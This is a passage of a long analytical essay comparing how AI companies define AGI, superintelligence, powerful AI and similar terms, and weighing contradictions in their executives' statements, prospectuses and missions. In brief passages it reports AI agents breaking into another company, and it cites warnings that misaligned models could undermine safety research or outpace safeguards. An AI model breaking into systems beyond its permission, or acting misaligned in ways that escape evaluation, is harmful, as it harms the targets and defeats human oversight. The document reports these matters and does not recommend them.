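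Suppose a system runs research laboratories better than any person using the best AI tools. Voters don't trust it, though, and most would never accept a machine as president. Altman joined the three jobs with "or", so read literally, his definition includes this system because it excels at one of them. If he meant that a system must be able to do all three, whether this one qualifies depends on what a president's job includes.

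If a president's job is to make good decisions about budgets and wars, the system might still do it best, and voters' distrust would only stop it from getting the job. But presidents also have to win over legislators and calm the public in a crisis, which nobody can do well without trust. If the job includes these tasks, the system fails, though it might pass thirty years later without having improved, once people had grown used to machines. Poor social skills would be a real shortfall in the system's ability, and Bostrom's 1998 definition counts social skills. But if people won't listen to a machine simply because it is a machine, the problem is their attitude rather than its ability.

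A person could deliver the system's speeches to help separate the two explanations. If voters trusted the speaker, the system would evidently have the skill. But the president would then be a person assisted by AI, and Altman's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform such a person.

Letting the human use AI also complicates the comparison with the head of a laboratory. If she can consult the same system, she can match it by following all its advice, so it outperforms her only if her changes make the decisions worse overall. If the system gets 90 of every 100 decisions right, and she overrules it nine times wrongly and once rightly, she makes 82 good decisions, eight fewer than the system would alone. Read this way, Altman's definition marks the point at which human judgement no longer helps, which would be worth knowing. If she can use only weaker AI, the standard depends on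 which product she has, as it did for the workers in OpenAI's charter.

An outsider could in principle compare laboratories run by AI systems with laboratories run by people, given many years and enough laboratories of each kind. Nobody could compare presidents this way, because a country has only one at a time and historians still argue about which past presidents did well.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a set of proposals for sharing the gains from AI, defined superintelligence more briefly, as AI systems "capable of outperforming the smartest humans even when they are assisted by AI". This definition kept the comparison with AI-assisted humans but no longer mentioned jobs, so it didn't specify what the systems must be better at. Read literally, it would include a chess program that beat every grandmaster assisted by a weaker program.

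### Personal, humanist and safe superintelligence

In January 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company needed to build for general intelligence. On 30 June 2025 he told staff, in a memo that Fortune (2025) obtained, that superintelligence was "coming into sight". He put Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and a month later published a letter about "personal superintelligence".

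As evidence that superintelligence was near, Zuckerberg wrote in the letter that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves. He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable", according to SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025). In a passage that TipRanks quotes, he expects AI to enable discoveries that nobody can imagine today. That suggests a high level of ability, but he does not specify how high.

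Zuckerberg was much more specific about what the system is for. He said it would help people achieve their goals, have adventures, be better friends and become who they want to be. He claimed that rivals instead want superintelligence "directed centrally towards automating all valuable work".

The contrast concerns how a model is used, not how capable it is. If two companies trained identical models, and one rented its model to employers to replace their staff while the other gave everybody access, only the second would have built personal superintelligence in Zuckerberg's sense. An app that reminded people of their friends' birthdays and suggested good presents would also serve his purpose, even though it would surpass people at very little. *The Endless Rebranding of AI* by Siegler quotes an interview in which Zuckerberg said that much of what people care about is "relatively simpler things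 in their lives".

Zuckerberg also promised personal superintelligence "for everyone" in an Instagram video that Fortune (2025) reported. This plan for distribution is easier to check than the rest because an outsider can find out who has access to Meta's best model and what they pay for it.

Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, spoke of "humanist superintelligence" in July 2025, days after Zuckerberg began using "personal superintelligence" in interviews. That November, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025) defined humanist superintelligence as "incredibly advanced AI capabilities that always work for, in service of, people and humanity". Suleyman separately describes superintelligence, without the adjective, as AI that goes far beyond human performance at all tasks.

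"Humanist" therefore describes whom the system serves, but Suleyman also limits what it can do. It should be "problem-oriented", tend towards a single domain, and not be highly autonomous. A system that only diagnoses illness, which Bostrom would call domain-specific, is not far beyond people at all tasks, so a humanist superintelligence need not be a superintelligence even by Suleyman's own definition.

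Suleyman doesn't say how capable a system must be within its domain to count as superintelligence, either. He reports that MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system from Microsoft, reached 85% on a set of very difficult published cases, while human doctors reach about 20% at most. That is far better than the doctors, at least on written cases. Yet the "medical superintelligence" he expects within a few years would have "expert level performance" at diagnosis, which means it would match good specialists. Another of his examples, an AI companion for everyone, would help people learn, get things done and feel supported, so it is hard to see how it could be limited to one domain.

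The definition of humanist superintelligence includes the word "always", so a system that turned against people would never have qualified. Defining the term this way is therefore not evidence that Microsoft or anyone else can build such a system. Suleyman writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring answer to how one could guarantee the safety of a system that keeps getting smarter than people. He argues that narrower systems are easier to contain. He may well be right, but that is a reason to build something other than superintelligence in the usual sense.

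Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Sutskever co-founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024, put a similar promise in its name. Siegler suspects that Sutskever wanted to make his intentions clear before other companies took over the word. The company announced that a safe superintelligence would be its only product, but did not say how capable or how safe it would have to be. Outsiders cannot test the promise of safety without a product or a standard.

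### Smarter than all of humanity

Other executives do set a very high level of intelligence. Musk predicted in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than all humans combined by 2029. In June 2024, Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, told shareholders that artificial superintelligence would be 10,000 times as intelligent as people.

Son's figure requires a unit of intelligence, which nobody has. IQ scores don't provide one because they rank people against each other, so someone with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 70. Speed has a unit, but greater speed doesn't imply greater intelligence, since a pocket calculator multiplies long numbers thousands of times faster than most people.

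In Musk's comparison, the combined ability of humans could mean the total amount of mental work they do or what humanity can discover when its best minds cooperate. Enough copies of a mediocre program could exceed the first but might never come close to the second. Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*, find the same ambiguity in companies' definitions of AGI, where "humans" could mean the best person at a task, a random person, an average or even all of humanity.

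### Powerful AI and useful general intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI and says he has always thought of it as a marketing term. He prefers "powerful AI", by which he means a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and mathematics. Field, in The Verge, lists what such a system could do: prove unsolved theorems, write compelling novels, work on a task for days or weeks, and take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. In his original 2024 essay, Amodei adds that the computers used to train the system could run millions of copies of it, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

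Amodei's definition specifies more than any other executive's discussed here, including the reference group, speed and how long the system can work alone. It also requires much more capability than most definitions of AGI, such as Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult. The level he sets is not far short of Bostrom's superintelligence. Field's view that the new phrases all mean the same thing is least convincing for Amodei's definition.

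Outsiders can check some of the properties separately, for example by examining a mathematical proof or measuring speed. But no test determines whether a system is smarter than a Nobel laureate, and there is no Nobel prize for mathematics or programming. Amodei also doesn't specify whether a system would count if it had every other property but couldn't write good novels. Someone may soon have to settle this, because he has said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026.

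Ben Mann, another founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and has proposed a simpler measure. Fletcher and Khan explain the term through his "Economic Turing Test". An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer hires it after a trial without knowing it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when systems can pass the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Mann weights work by wages, while OpenAI's charter leaves the weighting open. In the hypothetical economy where desk tasks earn 40% of wages and physical tasks 60%, a system that could do all the desk work but no physical work would fail Mann's test. An outsider could run the test, but would have to deceive many employers, who might notice that the new hire never appears in person.

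Amazon's "useful general intelligence" means "AI that makes us smarter and gives us more agency", or practical AI that does things for customers and makes them more productive. This definition states a purpose but sets no level of capability, and even a spreadsheet makes an accountant more productive. Amazon could make the phrase testable by stating how much more productive its customers should become, but it has not.

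### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Some of the replacement terms come from outside companies. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026) argued that AGI is a poor goal because human intelligence isn't general. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and they don't notice what they are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever, is weak compared with ordinary chess programs.

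Hassabis and Musk objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They consider a brain general because, with enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real people have little time, memory or data and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. The two sides disagree about how wide a range of tasks an intelligence must handle to be called general, though each could accept the other's facts.

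The paper's map of definitions is useful whichever side is right. One axis separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn them. The other is the scope of those tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. Most definitions fall into three clusters: "adaptive generalists", which learn efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings; "cognitive mirrors", which reproduce human mental abilities; and "economic engines", which do valuable work. Chollet's definition is closest to the first cluster, Hendrycks and colleagues' to the second, and OpenAI's charter to the third.

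Goldfeder and colleagues require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they find that all the popular ones fail. Several of these verdicts seem too harsh. They call OpenAI's wording inconsistent because paid work is only a subset of tasks and so isn't general. But this is an objection to the name "AGI", and changing the name wouldn't make OpenAI's test easier or harder to apply. They also claim that Morris and colleagues' definition, human-level performance across a wide range of tasks, isn't feasible with finite resources, but people already do this with finite brains.

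As an alternative to AGI, Goldfeder and colleagues propose the term superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) for a system that can learn to outperform people at everything people do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system learns. They emphasize learning because they expect specialists to beat generalists, so one system might learn to predict protein structures and another to fold laundry.

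SAI does not fully meet the paper's own requirement that a definition be assessable. An outsider can time how fast a system learns a given task, but the definition doesn't specify how fast is fast enough. Suppose one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and cooking in a year, and another needs a week for each. Which is closer to SAI depends on how much each task matters, and Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge they haven't defined "utility". The scope also varies. In the abstract, SAI must exceed people at anything "important" they can do, but in the formal definition it must exceed them at any task.

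### An automated researcher

OpenAI has also adopted milestones that avoid the word AGI. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* connects Altman's dislike of the term with the company's turn towards AI that can do research on its own. On 28 October 2025, the day of the new agreement with Microsoft, Altman said OpenAI hoped to have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028.

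Nine days later, in *AI progress and recommendations*, OpenAI wrote that its systems seemed more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. It did not explain what the percentage measured. A system that could do 80% of a researcher's tasks but never think of a worthwhile research question might be close to a researcher or only a good assistant. OpenAI also expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028. Other scientists can judge whether a discovery is new, but they would need records of the work to know how much of it the AI did.

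OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, a post from September 2026, that it had reached its milestone of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. This definition is clearer than most definitions of AGI because it specifies the kind of work, how long it would take a person, and the amount of supervision. However, OpenAI relied on its own measurements, so outsiders have to trust its account. An independent group could test the claim by giving the system new research tasks and having experts grade the results without knowing who had done them.

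Neither milestone requires a system to be good at anything except research. If Good was right, skill at research alone could be enough to start an intelligence explosion.

The table separates what each phrase sets from what someone outside the company could verify.

| Term | What it sets | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's superintelligence, 2023 | Level, relative to AGI | Very little without a definition of AGI |
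| Altman's candidate, December 2025 | Level, in three jobs | Perhaps the results of laboratories over many years |
| Personal superintelligence | Purpose and distribution | Who has access, and at what price |
| Humanist superintelligence | Purpose, with limits on domain and autonomy | Results in one field, such as diagnosis |
| Safe superintelligence | A safety condition | Nothing until the company states a standard |
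| Musk's and Son's comparisons | Level | Nothing without a unit |
| Powerful AI | Level, speed and autonomy | Speed, proofs and length of tasks |
| Transformative AI | Level, as a share of jobs by money | Whether employers hire the system |
| Useful general intelligence | Purpose | Whether customers become more productive, but not when it is enough |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Speed of learning | Speed on chosen tasks |
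| Automated research intern | Level, for one kind of work | The claim itself, if OpenAI allowed independent tests |
| Automated AI researcher | Level, for one kind of work | Finished research projects, once OpenAI defines success |

### Why the vocabulary changed

Executives who avoid the term AGI most often say it is too vague. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says he tends to avoid conversations about AGI because definitions differ so much that the difficulty of the problem "varies by factors of a trillion". Nadella has called claims to have reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, instead calls the term "outdated", according to Gizmodo. Fletcher and Khan report that she considers Claude, Anthropic's AI model, comparable to the company's top engineers at coding, so she may mean that AI already meets some definitions of AGI.

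The vagueness of "AGI" is a good reason to replace it with a clearer term, but most of the replacements are no clearer. Fortune (2026) reported in March that some computer scientists think companies like the term because it is ill-defined, which makes it easy to claim progress. If they are right, vagueness can't also be why the companies moved away from it. Amodei's list of properties is the best evidence that someone wanted more precision.

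Field suggests two further motives that the companies have not stated. One is public fear. Companies spent years warning that their technology might destroy everything, and the public eventually turned against the idea, so a friendlier phrase is easier to sell. This motive fits the terms "personal", "humanist" and "useful" very well, and Suleyman comes close to confirming it when he describes his vision as keeping humanity "at the top of the food chain". But it doesn't explain why Meta and Microsoft chose "superintelligence", which sounds more alarming than AGI.

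The other motive is OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, under which Microsoft could lose its rights if AGI is reached. The journalist Steven Levy, quoted by Siegler, wrote that OpenAI only had to show that its new models would make the $100 billion in profit, before earning it. Microsoft had to agree, but could not refuse unreasonably. Because so much depended on the term, Field writes, it was simplest not to say AGI at all. Altman did not avoid it consistently, since he spoke of AGI having gone by.

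For Microsoft, the contract is a better explanation. Siegler pointed out in July 2025 that the agreement barred Microsoft from working on AGI, and guessed that the term "humanist superintelligence" might let it build the most advanced models anyway. Suleyman confirmed part of this in November, when he told Fortune (2025) that the earlier limit on the size of Microsoft's models had been "a big limitation". The October agreement had removed the bar by then, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) notes that the new team came after that deal. The contract may therefore explain why Suleyman first used the phrase, but not why he kept using it once he no longer needed it.

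Competition probably matters as well. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in *‘It’s missing something’* (2025) that the rush to claim superintelligence reflects "competitive positioning" more than technical breakthroughs. Eryk Salvaggio noted in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial* (2026) that OpenAI's policy proposals of April 2026 appeared as the company faced growing competition and prepared to sell shares to the public.

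The term "superintelligence" may help companies recruit, since an ambitious engineer may well prefer a superintelligence team to a product team. Meta hired Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, for its own superintelligence lab. The OpenAI text containing the July 2023 footnote and Suleyman's essay of November 2025 both invite researchers to apply for jobs. However, no company has given recruitment as its reason for adopting the new terms.

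Gizmodo offers the harshest explanation, that companies are backing away from AGI because the language models they have spent so much on can't achieve it. It cites Marcus, who has long argued that simply making models larger will not lead to AGI. This explanation fits poorly with what the companies did next. A firm that had privately given up on AGI would be unwise to promise superintelligence, which is harder to achieve, unless it expected nobody to hold it to a definition. In September 2026, OpenAI's president also went back to using the term AGI and claimed that the company had probably achieved it.

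## Whether companies say they are trying to build superintelligence

Several companies say they are trying to build superintelligence. OpenAI's position is less clear. One of its executives said in 2024 that building superintelligence was not the company's mission, but a year later its chief executive called it a superintelligence research company. These statements can both be accurate, because a company can work towards something outside its mission.

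### OpenAI's statements in 2023

In 2023 OpenAI mostly wrote about superintelligence as something to prepare for, which a company could do without intending to build it. That May, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international agency and forecast what AI might be able to do within ten years. In July OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It wrote that superintelligence would be "the most impactful technology humanity has ever invented" and could lead to human extinction, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*.

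Journalists described a stronger ambition. *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a 2023 magazine profile, claims that OpenAI's founders wanted AGI "and more": to "summon a superintelligence into the world". This is weak evidence because it is the writer's summary of what people had wanted eight years earlier. Levy (2023), in *What OpenAI Really Wants*, described the mission as building AGI and making it safe for humanity, but noticed that the staff casually used the term "super-intelligence".

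*OpenAI chief seeks new Microsoft funds to build 'superintelligence'*, a Financial Times interview from November reprinted by Today in the Markets, reports that Altman divided his time between research into "how to build superintelligence" and finding the computing power to do so. This sounds like more than preparation, but only the four quoted words are Altman's, and his next quoted remark is "The vision is to make AGI". He also said that there was "a long way to go" before AGI and that an idea was still missing, arguing that OpenAI's models, like Newton, would never invent calculus just by reading about geometry and algebra.

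The interview left it unclear whether Altman's goal was AGI or superintelligence. The headline mentions superintelligence, but the article's first sentence describes his vision as AGI, meaning software as intelligent as humans. The Decoder's *OpenAI's big goal is "magic intelligence in the sky"* presents AGI as the overarching goal.

By May 2024 the Financial Times was reporting that Altman spent half his time researching how to build superintelligence, but the original article didn't say how he divided his time. "Half" could even be too low, since his work on computing power served the same purpose.

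### Anna Makanju's denial

On 28 May 2024 the Financial Times published an interview with Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, which OODA Loop reprints in part. "Our mission is to build AGI," she said. "I would not say our mission is to build superintelligence." She described AGI as capable of "cognitive tasks that are what a human could do today", and superintelligence as "orders of magnitude more intelligent than human beings on Earth". The newspaper wrote that she seemed to be backtracking on what Altman had said in November.

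Makanju's denial is accurate about the mission, since the charter commits OpenAI to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity and doesn't set superintelligence as a goal. If anything, she made the mission sound more modest than it is. The charter defines AGI as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, and a system that only equals people at mental tasks would not meet that definition.

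Makanju also set a very high standard for superintelligence, since "orders of magnitude", in the plural, means at least a hundred times. Suppose intelligence could be measured in units, and OpenAI wanted to build a system ten times as intelligent as the cleverest person alive. Bostrom would surely call that superintelligence. By Makanju's definitions, the system would be far beyond AGI but still not superintelligent, so she could have denied that OpenAI was pursuing superintelligence at all while the company went on building the system.

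Makanju's statement can be read charitably as distinguishing OpenAI's mission from an aim or a forecast. Altman's research interests were an aim, or at least one officer's aim, and the proposal for an international agency contained a forecast. Makanju was talking about what OpenAI had formally committed itself to do. An OpenAI spokesperson offered roughly this defence, saying that the company studies superintelligence as part of its AGI mission, according to Capelouto (2024), in *OpenAI forms safety council*. If "studies" means learning how to control a superintelligent system, Makanju and the spokesperson agree completely. If it includes Altman's research into how to build one, her denial was only about the wording of the mission.

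That would make it true but not very informative. A parcel company's mission might be to deliver anywhere in Europe, while its chief executive spends his days working out how to deliver in America. Its spokeswoman could truthfully say that delivering in America isn't the mission, but an American competitor would still have reason to worry.

On the critical reading, OpenAI's answer depends on who is asking. Makanju handled relations with governments, and OpenAI was trying to reassure policymakers that month, after several senior safety researchers had resigned and it had disbanded the superalignment team. When Altman gave his November interview, he was hoping to raise "a lot more" money from Microsoft and other investors, who might well prefer the more ambitious goal. "Superintelligence" was also a more alarming word than "AGI". The Verge's *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI* reported that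 Altman said at the DealBook Summit that December that many of the safety concerns "don't come at the AGI moment". If the worst dangers come later, an official who hears that a company is building only AGI has less reason to regulate it.

Altman and Makanju spoke to the same newspaper, so the same investors and officials could read both interviews. This makes it less likely that they were trying to tell two audiences different things. Makanju may have been more careful with the word than Altman was.

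OpenAI's research plans and budgets from the spring of 2024 would help to settle the matter. If OpenAI had no project aimed beyond human-level AI, the charitable reading is right. It would also help to compare what OpenAI told investors at the time with what it told governments. If it promised superintelligence in a fundraising document and mentioned only AGI in a government briefing the same month, that would be strong evidence for the critical reading. Musk's lawsuit has since made many of OpenAI's internal documents public, but they are mostly about who would control AGI.

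### OpenAI's statements since 2025

In 2025, just over seven months after Makanju's denial, Altman wrote on his blog that OpenAI was "beginning to turn our aim beyond" AGI, to superintelligence. The word "beginning" supports the charitable reading, because it implies that AGI had been the aim until then. But it fits badly with the November 2023 interview if Altman was already working out how to build superintelligence at that time.

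Altman was clearer in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025, where he wrote that OpenAI was, "before anything else", a "superintelligence research company". The rest of the essay shows that he meant building superintelligence as well as studying it. He wrote that humanity was close to building it, that the whole industry was "building a brain for the world", and that after solving the alignment problem the next step might be to make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

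Two months before the essay, OpenAI's lawyers had described its mission more broadly in their court answer to Musk, as concerning AI "with the ability to outperform humans". That phrase covers both AGI and superintelligence. In 2018 Clark had also used a broad term, "powerful artificial intelligence", when he spoke to a House committee. Neither statement was false, but a judge or a member of Congress would have learned less from them about OpenAI's plans than a reader of Altman's blog.

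OpenAI's mission is still to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, according to the principles Altman published in April 2026, which The Independent's *OpenAI outlines plans to create superhuman AI* (2026) quotes. In the principles, superintelligence appears in a warning about power, as something that "a small handful of companies" might end up controlling. OpenAI's stated goal in the same passage is to give "truly general AI" to as many people as possible. The Independent used "superhuman AI" in its headline and "human-level artificial intelligence" in its first sentence, which is understandable given the document it was summarising. Makanju's 2024 statement would still be accurate about the mission today.

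Altman still talks openly about superintelligence. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, Fortune (2026) reported that he embraced the development of superintelligent AI and expected it to be "hugely positive, awesome for the world". In September, Saini and Wang reported in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, he called even a 10% risk that AI would cause human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". These remarks are compatible, since he can expect a wonderful result and still think the chance of a terrible one is too high. But if he believes the risk is anywhere near 10%, he needs to explain why OpenAI should keep working towards superintelligence.

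### Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic

Microsoft has a team with "superintelligence" in its name, but the "humanist" kind that Suleyman wants to build, mostly limited to one domain, may not meet his own definition of superintelligence. After the Musk trial, an interview appeared under the headline *Microsoft's AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won't take your job*. A system far better than people at all tasks could presumably do most jobs, so the reassurance makes more sense for the narrower kind. It could also mean that employers will keep people on for other reasons.

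In January 2024, Zuckerberg spoke of building "general intelligence" at Meta. In the summer of 2025, he said the company was trying to build superintelligence, first in a memo to staff and a month later in a public letter. He has never said how capable either kind of system would be, so it is unclear whether superintelligence is a more ambitious goal or a new name for the same one.

Google DeepMind's best-known executives talk about AGI. Its researchers have proposed a scale of AI performance that extends beyond Competent AGI to systems that outperform everybody, but including that level does not mean the company plans to build such systems.

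Musk, who founded xAI, has made predictions about AI smarter than all humans combined, and Capelouto describes him as trying to lead the way in developing superintelligence. His statements about AGI are less consistent. In 2024 he told a court that OpenAI had already built it, and in 2026 he told his followers that Tesla would be one of the companies to make it.

Anthropic avoids the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" when it describes its goal, but Amodei's "powerful AI" is close to Bostrom's superintelligence. His public statements don't deny that Anthropic wants to build such a system, so Anthropic doesn't have the kind of contradiction that OpenAI has. Someone who searched his statements only for the word "superintelligence" could still underestimate what he has in mind.

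### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States has to publish a prospectus describing its business and risks. Prospectuses are more informative than interviews because investors can sue over false statements in them.

Not all of the AI companies' filings are public yet. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. OpenAI also announced a confidential filing that June, as CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported, but had not published it when Anthropic's prospectus came out. SpaceX, which owns xAI, went public in June, and its amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, is available to read. Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, were already listed and publish annual reports.

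In its S-1 filing, Anthropic gives its "Company Purpose" as developing advanced AI "for the benefit of humanity". The term appears 42 times in the filing, according to *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Anthropic says it can't assure investors that it will achieve this purpose. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share the concern.

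CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* calls the warning a "stark contrast" to the founding mission. The two conflict less than this suggests, because a surgeon can operate for the patient's benefit and still warn that the operation might kill. David Hsu of the Wharton School, quoted by CBS News, makes the better objection that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. A surgeon also has the patient's consent, whereas most of the people Anthropic's technology might harm will never buy its shares and so won't have accepted the risk as investors do.

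In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic plays down existential risk in its prospectus, mentioning it only briefly and "only in the passive voice". One of the warnings does use the passive to describe AI systems that are "misused, replicated, weaponized, or allowed to operate" with a high degree of autonomy, and it doesn't specify who would allow this. Amodei has been blunter in public, putting the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. But elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic is direct about its own models. It warns that they do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work.

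Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, the plan is better evidence of Anthropic's goal than its stated purpose, which mentions only "advanced AI". Good expected an intelligence explosion once machines could design better machines, so Anthropic would be telling investors that it plans to start the process Good described. That wouldn't show that the plan will work or that Anthropic expects an explosion, though the company does warn that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

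The length of the risk section in a prospectus is a poor guide to how worried the company is. Anthropic devotes 93 of 335 pages to risks (about 28%), and SpaceX devotes 38 of more than 250 (at most about 15%). Companies have to disclose their risks and have good legal reasons to list too many, so a warning about something doesn't mean the company expects it to happen.

SpaceX's statements on another subject are a clear example of how the legal setting changes what a company says. Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026) reports company warnings about data centres in orbit and settlements on Mars that are far more cautious than Musk's public statements in the preceding weeks. The difference need not mean that he had changed his mind. The law can also keep a company quiet. Anthropic declined to answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about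 its prospectus, citing the rules on what a company may say while preparing to sell shares.

OpenAI's prospectus, once it is public, should be the best evidence yet of whether the company regards superintelligence as its business. Altman said in September 2026 that safety concerns were a reason not to go public that year. In November, Brockman told a conference only that OpenAI would go public at "the right time for us" and that he had never felt more confident, Ryan reported in *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*. The two remarks are compatible, but OpenAI will have to give investors a single account of the risks in its prospectus.

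### Explaining the contradictions

A company's statements about building superintelligence can seem to contradict each other because its goal changed, because it changed its terms or what it meant by them, because two executives disagreed, or because the speakers were addressing different audiences. Dates help distinguish these explanations. A speaker whose goal has changed should give everyone the new answer afterward, while a speaker who is adapting to the audience should give different answers at about the same time. Disagreement between executives is the least likely explanation for OpenAI, since its spokesperson presented Altman's interest in superintelligence and Makanju's account of the mission as compatible.

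| Statements | Best explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Altman researches "how to build superintelligence" (2023); Makanju denies that it is the mission (2024) | Different audiences, with a denial that covers only the mission | Both spoke to the same newspaper |
| Makanju's denial (2024); Altman's "superintelligence research company" (2025) | The goal changed, as Altman announced in January 2025 | He described similar research in 2023 |
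| "Superintelligence research company" (2025); a mission that still concerns AGI (2026) | The word changed in Altman's description of the company but not in the mission | OpenAI may see superintelligence as a later stage of the same mission |
| Suleyman's superintelligence, better at all tasks; his "humanist" kind, mostly limited to one domain | The word changed its meaning | His AI companion would not fit in one domain |
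| Zuckerberg's "general intelligence" (2024); his "superintelligence" (2025) | The word changed | He may also have raised the goal |
| Musk tells a court that AGI exists (2024); he tells followers that Tesla will make it (2026) | Different audiences | Tesla could build AGI after OpenAI |
| Anthropic's purpose of benefiting humanity; its warning of existential risk (2026) | No contradiction, since one is an aim and the other a risk | None |

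## Why exact definitions are hard to reach and to keep

Companies could avoid many of these contradictions by defining AGI and superintelligence once and keeping to those definitions. Hardly anyone has managed this, including researchers with nothing to sell. AI's abilities may be too uneven for one definition, people may disagree about which abilities matter, tests may stop working, or speakers may prefer vague terms. Several of these explanations may be true at once, and the remedy depends on which ones are. Clearer wording would help people who misunderstand each other, but a company that profits from vagueness could ignore it.

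### Uneven abilities

Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, argues that people could once talk about AGI without agreeing on a definition because AI seemed likely to improve evenly. If AI had progressed from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee and then a person, it would have met all the usual definitions at roughly the same time. Instead, it has improved unevenly, so it may meet one definition long before it meets another.

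Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When AI was far from all of them, the term usefully distinguished a distant goal from programs that could only filter spam or read zip codes. Today's systems meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others. Toner notes that serious people claimed AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still thought it was at least a decade away.

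Two invented systems show how definitions of AGI can give opposite results. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs that contribute equally to its output. A system called Veteran outperforms people at 70 of them and works for weeks without supervision, but it needed 50,000 examples to learn each job and would need as many to learn another. A second system, Apprentice, can learn any job from 200 examples, as a person can, but has learned only five so far. Only Veteran is AGI under OpenAI's charter, while only Apprentice is AGI under ARC Prize's definition, which requires a system to learn any human skill as efficiently as people do. Further tests wouldn't settle which system is AGI, because people using either definition already agree about what the systems can do.

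Toner's argument explains why definitions disagree, but not why any single definition is inexact. OpenAI could specify which jobs count, how to weight them and how well a system must do them, and even a system with uneven abilities would then clearly pass or fail.

The disagreement also matters only while the gaps last. Scores on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness rose from almost nothing to 62.7% in about six months. If Veteran's ability to learn improved that quickly, it would soon meet both definitions, and few people would care which it had met first. Other gaps have lasted longer. Hendrycks and colleagues found that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could store long-term memories. Toner's argument is strongest for persistent weaknesses like this one.

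### A contested concept

Even if AI had improved evenly, people might still disagree about which abilities count as "general intelligence". The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, contrasted such disputes with ordinary ones. Two people who argue about whether a picture is in oils or tempera can examine the paint, since they agree on what the words mean. If they argue about whether it is a work of art, they may agree on every fact and still disagree, because one values skill and the other originality.

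Gallie thought that some concepts, such as art and democracy, lead to endless disputes of this second kind. People use such a concept to express approval, and it describes something with many parts, whose importance they rank differently. Its meaning can change as circumstances change, and each side knows that others dispute how it uses the concept.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, a June 2026 preprint by J. E. Aguilera Briones, applies this account to AGI. Aguilera Briones argues that "intelligence" expresses approval, covers many abilities and stays open to new cases, and that rivals use the word knowing that others disagree. If so, better evidence about what AI systems can do may not end the dispute. Someone who values useful work and someone who values quick learning could both watch Veteran and Apprentice for a year without changing their opinions.

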